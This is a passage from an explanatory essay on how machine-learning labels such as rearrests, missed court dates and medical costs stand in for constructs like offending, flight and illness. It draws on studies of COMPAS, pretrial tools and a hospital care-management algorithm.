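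Malik uses a diagram to show what the usual vocabulary leaves out. It adds the construct, *Z*, to the features *X* and label *Y*, with arrows from *Z* to both. In a system that recognises cats, *X* is a pattern of pixels, *Y* is a person's answer when asked whether the picture shows a cat, and *Z* is "cat-ness". A person might give the label "cat" to a painting of *Dinictis*, an extinct animal that looked like a big cat but belonged to another family, and not to a photograph of a well-camouflaged cat. Whether these labels are mistakes depends on whether the developer cares about zoology or about what people see. Someone who calls *Y* the truth has no obvious way to raise that question.

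Högberg and colleagues say that the field still has no standard vocabulary for the limits of its labels. It is less clear whether this causes the confusion. Guerdan's interviewees could reason about constructs without such a vocabulary, although they sometimes had trouble persuading others. One had built a latent variable model of students' "engagement" from several outcomes and showed it to software engineers and product managers, who distrusted the model when it contradicted their beliefs about a new feature. The data scientist expected questions such as "What is this actually measuring?" and found it easier to defend a single outcome that colleagues regarded as "hard data". The same question applies to the single outcome, but people seem not to ask it about a recorded fact.

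The idea that vocabulary is to blame is therefore mostly conjecture. None of these studies compares teams that use the terms with teams that don't. A better test may become possible as the terms spread. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), for instance, treats every human label as the result of both a latent property and the labeller's thinking and circumstances. But new terms may not be enough. According to *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025), even researchers who design measures of unfairness have concentrated on operationalization and neglected to define the construct first.

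### Leaving measurement to someone else

A developer can reasonably say that doctors should decide what counts as illness and teachers what counts as need. Malik accepts that machine learning can pass responsibility for measurement to whoever supplied the labels, and calls this "often fair as a division of labor". The common task framework has a similar division, in which impartial outsiders with the right expertise create the dataset and evaluate the models. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) recommends the framework for that reason, but also warns that communities that adopt it can become fixated on a single accuracy figure.

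The arrangement fails when nobody has done the earlier work. Researchers who label their own data, as many in Geiger's study did, can't blame a supplier. Old administrative records are a harder case. A school's attendance clerk records absences because the law requires it, not to measure anyone's need for help. If the developer and the school district each assume the other has checked what the records mean, nobody checks. Malik concludes that developers in this position must do the measurement themselves or at least state its uncertainties.

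In 2019, the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and colleagues gave a deeper reason for this habit. Computer science students learn to value *abstraction*, which means hiding the details of one part of a system so that people can use it without knowing how it works. A sorting routine works equally well on surnames and prices, and its author needn't know which it will sort. Selbst and colleagues argued that researchers who approach fairness in this way draw the boundary of the problem around features, labels and predictions, which leaves out the people and institutions that produced the labels. By the standards of good software design, a programmer shouldn't need to ask what a column means.

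Guerdan's interviews give this some support, because simplicity and portability were among the criteria that competed with validity. One interviewee's company made an essay-scoring tool used by schools across the country. The team considered combining several outcomes to get a more valid score, but dropped the idea because the "extra bells and whistles" led to "flakier code". The interviewee thought the loss of validity was minor. Engineering values affected the choice of label here, but this doesn't show that a training in abstraction was responsible, since anyone who had to keep the tool running in thousands of classrooms might have made the same choice.

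### Using the data that exist

Data scientists usually work with data that already exist, whereas a psychologist who wants to measure anxiety can write questions about it and then collect answers. In fieldwork with a corporate data science team, Passi and Barocas (2019) watched a business goal become a prediction task through repeated negotiation. The company sold car dealers the details of people who wanted to buy a car on credit, known as leads, and it wanted to improve the quality of those leads, which was the construct. The team changed its formulation several times as it found out which data it could get and which outcomes it could predict, and it came to use credit scores as a proxy for lead quality.

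Guerdan and colleagues found the same process in education and healthcare. Data scientists who insisted on designing the perfect measure first would often have had no project. "Ultimately, you can't create data that don't exist," one interviewee told them. Another, who worked on mathematics tutoring software, had proper reading scores from only a few schools. This data scientist could have asked schools to test pupils more often, but thought it wrong to take more time out of a crowded school year. Instead, the team predicted reading ability from pupils' work on an early lesson and compared the predictions with the scores it had.

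This explanation has the most direct evidence, since two separate studies recorded data scientists changing the outcome to suit the data. It accounts well for why people choose poor proxies, but not for why they forget that the measures are proxies. A district that lacks data may have to predict graduation, but nobody has to label the result "need", and one sentence would be enough to state the difference.

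Convenience also influences people who have other options. People who build tests for language models can write their own questions, yet Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of these tests used only material from datasets that were easy to get, and another 27.0% used some. If a test reuses problems from an exam that bans calculators, for example, its numbers will have been chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score is then weak evidence of how it would handle larger numbers.

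### A debate that computer scientists missed

Psychologists argued for a decade about how to tell whether a test is fair, and then largely stopped. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) reconstructed the debate, which began in the United States after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Anne Cleary proposed in 1968 that a test is biased against a group if it predicts lower college grades than members of the group go on to get. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed instead that applicants who would succeed should have the same chance of selection regardless of group. More than forty years later, computer scientists presented a very similar criterion as new. It is the half of what they call equal error rates that concerns people with the favourable outcome.

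This repetition is good evidence that the later researchers didn't know the earlier work. Most of them came from a field that had never learned it, so "forgetting" is the wrong word. Knowing the formulas wouldn't have helped them much with constructs anyway. Cleary's definition compares test scores with college grades and treats the grades as correct, just as a modern developer treats recorded graduation as correct. If lecturers marked one group too harshly, a test could pass Cleary's check by predicting the harsh marks accurately. The most useful habit computer scientists could have learned from psychologists was asking what the grades themselves measured.

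### Employment testing and the duty to validate

That habit did enter American employment rules. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the Civil Service Commission, and the Departments of Labor and Justice adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (NT Lakis, *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*). The Guidelines apply when a test or other hiring procedure has "adverse impact", meaning it selects people of one race, sex or ethnic group at a substantially lower rate than another. The employer must then show through a formal validation study that the procedure is related to the job, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

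In such a study, the employer can show that people with high scores do the job better, that the test is a fair sample of the work, or that it measures a construct that matters for the job. Under the Guidelines, employers who choose the first method must also examine their measure of job performance for anything that would unfairly raise or lower one group's scores. A warehouse that compares test results with supervisors' ratings, for example, has to check whether the supervisors underrate women. In machine learning terms, the employer has to check the label as well as how accurately the test predicts it.

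So people who build predictive tools can learn to draw the distinction, at least when skipping it may lose them a court case. Requests alone seem to have less effect. In 2022 conference organisers began asking researchers who submitted language-processing papers to complete a checklist on data, labelling and ethics. Reporting had been improving since 2018, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial immediate gain from the checklist, and reporting improved more slowly afterwards. The comparison with employment testing is imperfect, however, because many of the people who validate hiring tests are psychologists who learned about construct validity at university. The law may therefore be only part of the reason they draw the distinction.

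The US government is now dismantling the Guidelines. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) issued an opinion that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of the law against job discrimination. It objected to *disparate impact* liability, under which an employer can be liable for a procedure's unequal results even without intending to discriminate. The office also treats selection procedures as "presumptively job-related". Former heads of the agencies involved have attacked that standard, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. At the end of July the Office of Personnel Management removed references to the Guidelines from its federal hiring rules, though federal agencies must still use job-related procedures.

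The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has also proposed to rescind the Guidelines. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, but the Commission had not issued the rule when the National Law Review described the plan. In August, experts quoted in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (Maurer, 2026) advised employers not to abandon their validation studies.

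If the Guidelines are withdrawn, employers' behaviour will give some indication of why they validated tests. Those who did it only to satisfy federal agencies may stop, while those who rely on trained psychologists may continue. The result will be hard to interpret, because the opinion doesn't bind the courts and rejected applicants can still sue.

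## Risk: arrests as a stand-in for offending

An employer who validates a hiring test against supervisors' ratings should ask whether the supervisors are fair. American courts face a similar question when they use predictive tools to help decide whom to release before trial or how closely a probation officer should watch someone. The tools' makers say they predict "risk", but it isn't always clear what it is a risk of. A judge may worry that a defendant will commit another crime, hurt somebody or leave the country, while the records show whether the police arrested the defendant again, whether a court convicted them, and whether they missed a court date.

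Four invented defendants, all at home awaiting trial, show how easily these outcomes come apart:

| What he does next | Reoffending | Rearrest | Reconviction | Danger to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells stolen phones, and nobody catches him | Yes | No | No | No |
| Stands near a fight, and the police arrest him by mistake | No | Yes | No | No |
| Steals a coat and pleads guilty | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
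| Beats his partner, who tells nobody | Yes | No | No | Yes |

A model trained on rearrest would rate the bystander and the coat thief as high risk. Reconviction would be a better label for the bystander, but it would still miss the phone seller and the violent partner, because courts seldom convict people the police haven't arrested. Reconviction also depends on what prosecutors choose to charge and who accepts a plea bargain.

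### COMPAS and its label

COMPAS, the Northpointe tool that scores defendants from one to ten, uses official records and interviews. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) dates the first version to 1998 and lists 41 scales, covering topics from substance abuse to boredom. The two main risk scores are for general recidivism and violent recidivism. New York's version has separate scores for violence, recidivism and failure to appear in court, according to DPCA, the state's probation agency at the time.

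The ten-point score is a person's rank within a comparison group, not a probability. According to the guide, if a person scores 4, 60% of the group looks riskier and 30% looks less risky. The guide classes scores of 1 to 4 as low, 5 to 7 as moderate and 8 to 10 as high. Each agency chooses its comparison group, which might be prisoners, people on probation or a mixture, so the same answers could produce a moderate score at one agency and a high score at another.

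Jacobs and Wallach note that, for the general score, COMPAS's documentation defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". An arrest for stealing a coat therefore counts as much as an arrest for armed robbery, and a judge who reads the general score as a measure of danger is using the wrong score. In *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study*, Lansing (2012) checked the tool's accuracy against the same kind of label, rearrest for any felony or misdemeanor over two years. Checking predictions against rearrests can't show whether arrests are a good guide to crime.

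Northpointe's guide compares the scores to car insurance, where companies study which drivers have the most accidents that lead to claims. But claims are what cost an insurer money, while an arrest is only a sign that someone may have committed a crime.

### From an offence to an arrest record

Before an offence leads to an arrest, somebody usually has to report it or an officer has to see it. The police then have to record it, identify and find a suspect, and decide to make an arrest. A national survey of victims suggests that the police heard about only two in five violent incidents in 2019. If they made an arrest in half of those, about a fifth of violent offences would lead to an arrest. The police also sometimes arrest the wrong person.

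Any of these steps can work differently for different groups. Police see more drug dealing in places where they patrol more. Beckett and colleagues found that concentrating police in parts of Seattle led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. In national surveys, white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it.

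The same process produces the criminal records that developers use as features. If the police watch a neighbourhood closely for ten years, its residents will have more arrests both in the early years, which a model uses as an input, and in the later years, which it uses as a label. Past arrests will then predict future arrests partly because the police kept patrolling the same place, so some of the model's accuracy on held-out data will reflect policing rather than offending.

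### Are arrests for violence a better label?

Defenders of risk tools make a good case for counting only arrests for violence. Officers have less discretion over whether to arrest someone for a stabbing than for cannabis possession. The racial make-up of people arrested for violence also roughly matches victims' descriptions of their attackers. Several earlier studies even found that when police knew about a violent crime, they arrested Black offenders less often than white ones.

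In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this reply on police records from 16 American states between 2007 and 2016. They kept the about 3.5 million incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white, and calculated how often these incidents led to an arrest.

| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
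|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |

The groups are fairly close for murder and rape, which supports the defence. The gaps for assault and robbery are large and run in the opposite direction to the gap in drug arrests.

Much of the gap comes from geography. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, the arrest rate was 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, the police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but Memphis alone accounted for half of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with white offenders. Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for low arrest rates in places like Memphis. Police may put less effort into less serious crimes when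 the victims are Black, and residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. If the first explanation is right, arrest records understate Black offenders' crimes because the police neglected Black victims.

A tool's label is usually whether a person had at least one new arrest, so these gaps distort the label most for people who offend only once or twice. If one man in Memphis and one in Nashville each commit a single assault that the police hear about, their chances of arrest are 26% and 54% at the rates above. If each man commits five such assaults and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one arrest is 78% in Memphis and 98% in Nashville. A tool trained on the whole state would tend to underestimate the risk of reoffending among people like those in Memphis.

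Some crimes are also less likely than others to lead to an arrest. Because so few rapes do, a tool trained on arrests for all violent crimes may give a low score to someone who is likely to commit rape and a higher one to someone equally likely to commit assault.

A developer can't correct for all this by adding or subtracting a fixed amount for race, because the effect of race on the chance of arrest varies with the kind of incident. After Fogliato and colleagues accounted for weapons, injuries, location and other details, white offenders were generally more likely than Black offenders to be arrested when the victim was white, but the difference shrank or reversed when the victim was Black. The records also cover only crimes known to the police, and some agencies may leave out incidents that didn't end in an arrest, which would make those agencies look more effective than they are. The records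 don't identify offenders either, so nobody can use them to follow a person from one offence to the next.

The study gives the defence reasonable support for murder and rape if the only concern is race. It gives much less support for a label that combines all violent arrests, most of which are for assault, and none for COMPAS's general score, which also counts drug arrests.

### How many hidden offenders would change the verdict?

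Even when nobody knows how many offences are missing from the data, a researcher can ask how many would have to be missing to overturn a finding. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova did this for COMPAS in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020), using data from Broward County, Florida. They call people who reoffend without being caught "hidden recidivists". For simplicity, they assume that the data contain no false arrests and that only white defendants have hidden offences, so the number of hidden offences represents how many more go unrecorded among white defendants than among Black defendants.

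In the recorded data, COMPAS has an area under the curve of about 0.69 for both Black and white defendants. If 5% of the white defendants reoffended without being arrested, their true figure could be between 0.63 and 0.76. If 12% did, which would make the two groups' reoffending rates equal, it could be between 0.51 (barely better than guessing) and 0.84.

In the dispute between the news organisation ProPublica and Northpointe over whether COMPAS was biased, the tool's defenders pointed out that Black and white defendants with the same score had similar rearrest rates. This finding is fragile, because a standard statistical test would reject it if just 20 more white defendants, all with a score of 8, had reoffended without being rearrested. That is an extreme case, since the gap between white and Black defendants was already largest at that score. When Fogliato and colleagues prevented the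 hidden cases from being concentrated at one score, the number needed rose to 30.

They also built a score from Pennsylvania sentencing records that appeared to overestimate white offenders' risk. The records show 13,552 white offenders who reoffended. If another 1,001 (about 7% of the new total) reoffended but were never caught, the apparent bias could disappear. Lowering white offenders' scores to correct it might then make the scores worse at predicting crime.

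This method shows only what could be true. Nobody knows whether there are 20 hidden recidivists in the Broward data or how they scored, and a failed statistical test doesn't necessarily mean that the error is large enough to matter. For assault and robbery, the later study of arrest rates suggests that more of the hidden offenders may be Black. Still, the calculations establish that equal rearrest rates at each score are weak evidence of equal reoffending rates.

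### When more information makes a score worse

As the earlier example of incomplete bullying records showed, a feature can improve predictions of a label but worsen predictions of the construct. Developers risk this when they give a model every feature they have and expect it to ignore whatever doesn't help, as they often do. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) explains why a feature is especially likely to have this effect when the other features include past arrests.

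Suppose two men each have three arrests for minor offences. Police make an arrest for 30% of such offences where the first man lives and 10% where the second lives, so the first has probably committed about 10 offences and the second about 30. Suppose also that the average for men like them is 20, and that people tend to move halfway back towards the average in the next period. We would then expect the first man to commit 15 offences and the second 25, which at their local arrest rates means 4.5 arrests for the first and 2.5 for the second.

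Suppose one man commits fewer crimes than another but is more likely to be arrested because police patrol his neighbourhood more heavily. A model that knows where the two men live will correctly predict more arrests for the first man. A judge who treats this prediction as a forecast of crime will detain the wrong man. Without the neighbourhood data, the model would give both men the same score, which is also wrong but less so.

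The general rule concerns a feature *Z*, such as neighbourhood, and the other features *X*. With *Y* for the label and *Y∗* for the construct, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that leaving *Z* out gives better predictions of *Y∗* if

*Cov(Y, Z | X) > 0* and *Cov(Y∗, Z | X) < 0*

or if both signs are reversed. (The proof assumes that the full model's prediction changes in a straight line with *Z*.) The first expression means that among people with the same *X*, a higher *Z* goes with more arrests. The second means that it goes with less crime. If the label differs from the construct only by random error unrelated to the features, the usual advice is right and more information helps.

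They also tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted rearrest from age and number of past arrests, and another also used whether the arrest was in a heavily policed area. Since nobody has a record of true reoffending, they simulated it under different assumptions. The simpler model predicted simulated reoffending better when people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and number of past arrests. The fuller model did better when they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

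The simulation can't show which assumption is right. Police may patrol an area heavily because it has more crime, and living there might make a person more likely to reoffend. A developer can calculate the first covariance from the data but needs a theory of crime and policing to guess the sign of the second. Removing neighbourhood as an input doesn't correct the arrest record either, since the model still treats two men with three arrests each the same.

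### People whom the judge detained

Even a perfect record of crime would not show what jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them, since someone in jail can't miss a court date or rob a shop. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*, because the outcomes available for training depend on earlier human decisions. Liu and colleagues point out that it affects many systems that screen people in or out. For example, a bank never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan.

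Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge releases 60 of them, and the police later rearrest 12 (20%). A developer who trains a model on the released defendants will assume that the other 40 would be rearrested at the same rate. That is fair if the judge chose at random, but the judge may have noticed things that aren't in the data, such as a threat in the courtroom or a mother who promised to drive her son to every hearing. If the judge had released everyone, the rearrest rate could have been as low as 12%, if none of the other 40 were rearrested, or as high as 52%, if all of them were.

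*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) handles this uncertainty by calculating a range instead of a single figure. Extra assumptions narrow the range, but the narrower range is only as believable as those assumptions. In the example, if the detained defendants are at least as risky as the released ones but no more than twice as risky, the overall rate would be between 20% and 28%.

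Another approach uses differences between judges. Some courts assign cases more or less at random, so each judge sees similar defendants, but some judges release more of them. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes how Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used these differences to compare algorithms with judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 60. A researcher can use a risk score to pick 20 of the lenient judge's 80 to detain, then compare rearrests among the remaining 60 with rearrests among the strict judge's 60. If there are fewer rearrests among the remaining 60, the score was a better basis for choosing whom to detain than the strict judge's judgment.

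This method provides evidence that the records seem to lack, but none about the 20 people whom even the lenient judge detained. It also counts arrests, so the score may do better by predicting where the police will be. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) again finds that if judges see information the algorithm lacks, the data in general give only a range for the answer.

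### Flight and missed court dates

Courts also detain people who might flee, and missed court dates have become a proxy for flight. In *Defining Flight Risk*, Gouldin criticizes judges, scholars and lawmakers for using "flight risk" and "risk of nonappearance" interchangeably, while pretrial tools predict only whether a defendant will miss a court date.

Gouldin divides missed court dates into three kinds. True flight means leaving the area where the case is. Local absconding means staying nearby but persistently hiding from the court. The rest is "low-cost nonappearance", in which people forgot the date, were ill, couldn't find childcare or had no way to get there. In American data from 2009, 17% of felony defendants on pretrial release missed at least one hearing. Most of them returned to court within a year. Only 3% of all released defendants were still missing after that, including some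 who never left town.

Using missed court dates as a proxy may misidentify which defendants are dangerous to release, as well as miscount them. Fleeing usually takes money, whereas missing court because of a missed bus or a shift that can't be swapped mainly happens to poor people. A tool trained on missed dates could therefore rate a cleaner with two children and no car as a higher risk than a businessman with a passport and a house abroad. They also call for different remedies, since a judge could take the businessman's passport, but a reminder and a lift to court would help the cleaner more.

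Courts record missed dates differently. Some record a failure to appear as soon as the defendant is absent. Others call the family, give the defendant another chance, and record a failure only if the judge issues a warrant. Two defendants with the same habits can therefore have different labels. They can later have different risk scores too, because past failures to appear have become the main input for predicting new ones.

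Gouldin suggests that developers use missed court appearances as a stand-in for flight because attendance records are easy to obtain, and because a broad category is easier to predict than a rare one, which lets developers claim more success. The first reason is probably more important, since courts seldom record flight separately. In an earlier article, *Disentangling Flight Risk from Dangerousness* (2016), Gouldin argues that judges who consider flight and danger together may overestimate both.

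### Scores compared with judges

None of this proves that courts would do better without scores. Judges look at the same arrest records and missed dates, often because the law requires it, so the distortion would remain without the tool. Gouldin adds that judges tend to overestimate the danger of releasing people and to detain too many. A score that puts most defendants in the low category might lead judges to release some of them, even if it ranks them badly. However, a judge can ask why someone missed a hearing, which is information missing from a tool that only counts missed hearings.

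*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that statistical predictions beat expert judgement in many tasks. But comparing a judge with a model on rearrest data favours the model, just as graduation records would be an unfair test of a counsellor looking for unhappy pupils. Suppose a judge detains a man whose partner is afraid of him, and releases a man who will probably be caught with cannabis again. The judge may predict rearrests less accurately than the model and still have protected more people. Judges' record of detaining too many people is a reason to doubt that they use their discretion this well.

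Courts adopted the tools widely before researchers had settled these questions. By 2019, 49 of California's 58 counties were using one, according to a report reproduced in the Ohio Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Pretrial and Risk Assessment Tool List* (2017, revised 2020). By 2020, worries about bias had kept Ohio from requiring the tools statewide, and the Pretrial Justice Institute, a national reform group, had withdrawn its support for their widespread use.

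*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) tests whether COMPAS scores predict rearrest better than they predict traits they shouldn't measure. In the Broward County data, the area under the curve is 0.70 for rearrest within two years, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black. After adjusting the scores to fit each outcome, Coston couldn't show that COMPAS predicts rearrest better than it predicts either trait, though the result for race narrowly missed the significance threshold (p = 0.0255, where 0.025 was needed).

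Coston treats the result as inconclusive. The age result also calls for caution because uncommon outcomes are easier to predict with a small average error, even for a useless score. If a fifth of defendants were under 25, giving everyone a 20% chance of being under 25 would produce an average squared error of 0.16, while giving everyone a 50% chance of an outcome that happens half the time would produce 0.25. Adjusting the scores to each outcome doesn't remove this advantage. Young people may also commit more crime, in which case a good measure of risk would partly predict youth. Passing the test wouldn't have shown that COMPAS was valid either, because the test relies on rearrest being an acceptable stand-in for reoffending and, as Coston notes, leaves out the defendants whom judges detained.

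## Need: medical spending as a stand-in for illness

Researchers can't check a crime risk score against the crimes that police missed, but they can check a medical score against patients' health, because hospitals record blood pressure and blood tests as well as bills. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues used such records to examine a score that hospitals relied on to find the patients in greatest need of care. The score predicted how much money their care would cost. The researchers could compare it both with actual costs and with measures of health, which are much closer to need. Such a comparison is rarely possible for a widely used commercial system.

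### The programme and its score

American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for people with complex illnesses. A patient might get a dedicated nurse and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use predictive tools to decide whom to enrol. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

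Obermeyer and colleagues studied one of the largest of these tools at an academic hospital. The tool uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, it asked their primary care doctors to consider enrolling them.

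The data cover 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. All were insured, so lack of insurance can't explain the results. To measure health separately from cost, Obermeyer and colleagues counted each patient's active chronic conditions, such as diabetes and heart failure. They also measured the severity of common illnesses using test results, including blood pressure, cholesterol, and HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months.

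### Equal scores, unequal health

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Compared with white patients who had the same score, Black patients also had systolic blood pressure 5.7 points higher and HbA1c 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier trials and long-term studies, gaps of this size imply differences in death rates of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

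Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a selection without this gap. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of the patients automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. (The paper's abstract could give the impression that these are percentages of all Black patients.)

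The second figure is stronger evidence of the size of the gap than of what a better tool would achieve. The simulation used patients' health in the year after the score's data ended, which a hospital can't know when it enrols them. It also added only Black patients, leaving out sick white patients below the cut-off.

### Why a check against the label would have passed it

The tool predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later had medical costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A developer who compared predicted and actual costs within each group would have found almost nothing wrong.

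Suppose a hospital spends $2,000 a year on each chronic condition of a white patient and $1,600 on each condition of a Black patient. A model that predicts spending perfectly gives the same score, $8,000, to a white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five. More accurate predictions can't remove this difference in illness, because the predictions are already perfect.

Annual medical spending was $1,801 lower for Black patients than for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 lower than for white patients with the same specific conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

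Comparing selection rates would have been even more misleading, because Black patients were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions against 1.2. They made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those the score selected, so the tool seemed to favour them. Their average spending was also higher, at $8,442 against $7,540. Neither comparison adjusts for how sick the patients were. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) describes bias from badly measured proxies as harder to detect than other kinds.

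The study doesn't establish why equally sick Black patients cost less. Poorer patients may struggle to get transport, childcare or time off work, even when they have insurance. Some Black patients distrust doctors, and some doctors treat Black patients differently. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. Black patients in the study had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which is consistent with poor access to routine care.

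Kusner and Loftus argue in a 2020 essay that developers should write down a causal model of such a process. The model would include access to care, even if nobody had recorded it, and developers would have to state how ethnicity affects access and how access affects costs. Stoyanovich and Wood include both the essay and the study in their course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

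### Three labels compared

Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in the label. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients to whom each model gave the highest scores.

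| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues stress that all three models predict all three outcomes reasonably well, while the share of selected patients who are Black nearly doubles from the first model to the third. This understates the benefit of changing the label. The third model's patients have about 40% more chronic conditions in total than the first model's, and nearly the same avoidable costs. A hospital that wanted to reach the sickest patients would prefer the third model even if it had no interest in racial equity.

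The hospital's doctors did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing the ones with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%. The doctors had access to information from patients' records, but they may also have had to consider things the data don't show, such as whether a patient wanted to take part.

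The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3,695,943 insured patients. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same features and training method but replaced the label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

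This is good evidence that changing a label can remove most of a measured gap without a new algorithm. But the trial used stored data, so it shows whom the new score would rank higher but not whether anyone got better care. It also depended on having health records for the same patients.

### From benefit to cost

A hospital wants to enrol the patients who would benefit most from the programme. Using predicted cost to choose them relies on three assumptions, each of which replaces one quantity with another that is easier to record.

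| Replacement | Assumption | A patient for whom it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Need for benefit | Those with the greatest need gain the most | A dying man whom extra appointments can't help |
| Illness for need | Sicker people need more help | A woman with one illness, no family nearby and ten pills a day to keep track of |
| Cost for illness | Equally sick people receive equally expensive care | A cleaner who loses a day's pay whenever she sees a specialist |

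Obermeyer and colleagues tested the last assumption and found that it failed differently for Black and white patients. They describe the first as a key assumption of the health systems. It turns a hard causal problem, estimating how much the programme would help each person, into pure prediction of the kind that Kleinberg and colleagues recommended in 2015. (Obermeyer and Mullainathan wrote that paper with them.)

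The study provides little evidence about the programme's benefits. The analysis relied on the programme having no large effect on patients' health in the year of the comparison, because a large effect would have made the patients with the highest scores look healthier. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks that ruled out a large effect, which makes their comparison more trustworthy but doesn't show which patients gain from enrolling.

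### Illness that never reaches the record

Diagnosis counts measure illness better than spending does, but like spending, they record what doctors did. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, point out that health data measure both the label and the features imperfectly. They warn that models trained on such data can reproduce or magnify errors in human judgement.

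*Lost in Thought* (2017), in the New England Journal of Medicine, describes a hypothetical, highly accurate algorithm that uses health records to predict which emergency patients are at high risk of stroke. A stroke enters those records only if the patient seeks help, a doctor suspects a stroke, and someone enters the right code. If two men wake up with a weak arm, one might go to hospital and have a scan while the other stays at home until the arm recovers. Both may have had a stroke, but only the first man's could be labelled as one in the records.

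The features have the same problem, just as past arrests do in a risk score. A model might learn that a routine screening test predicts stroke only because people who get screened are also more likely to seek care when an arm goes numb.

The health measures in the 2019 study could be wrong for similar reasons. If doctors miss more illness among Black patients, the average of 4.8 conditions is an undercount and the true gap is wider. Blood tests might overstate the gap if Black patients tend to have them only when they already feel ill, since the results would then make the group look sicker than it is. Blood pressure is probably less affected, since staff take it at so many appointments. Because these measures have different weaknesses and nearly all show Black patients to be sicker, the direction of the result is hard to doubt, though its size is less certain.

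### What would have happened under different care

Even a perfect record of patients' health may be the wrong label. Tal (2023) gives a well-known example from the 1990s in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*. Rich Caruana helped develop models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. His neural network predicted deaths well, with an area under the curve of 0.86. But another model, trained on the same data, learned the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

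Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so doctors often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. The hospital had recorded the deaths correctly, so the labels contained no errors in the usual sense, but a hospital that followed the model trained on them would have sent people with asthma home.

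Suppose, for illustration, that 6% of patients with asthma die after intensive care, but 20% would die if they stayed at home. Among other patients, 10% die after ordinary hospital care and 12% would die if they stayed at home. A model trained on recorded deaths gives the other patients priority because their recorded death rate is higher, at 10% against 6%. Yet hospital treatment saves 14 in every 100 patients with asthma and only 2 in every 100 of the others.

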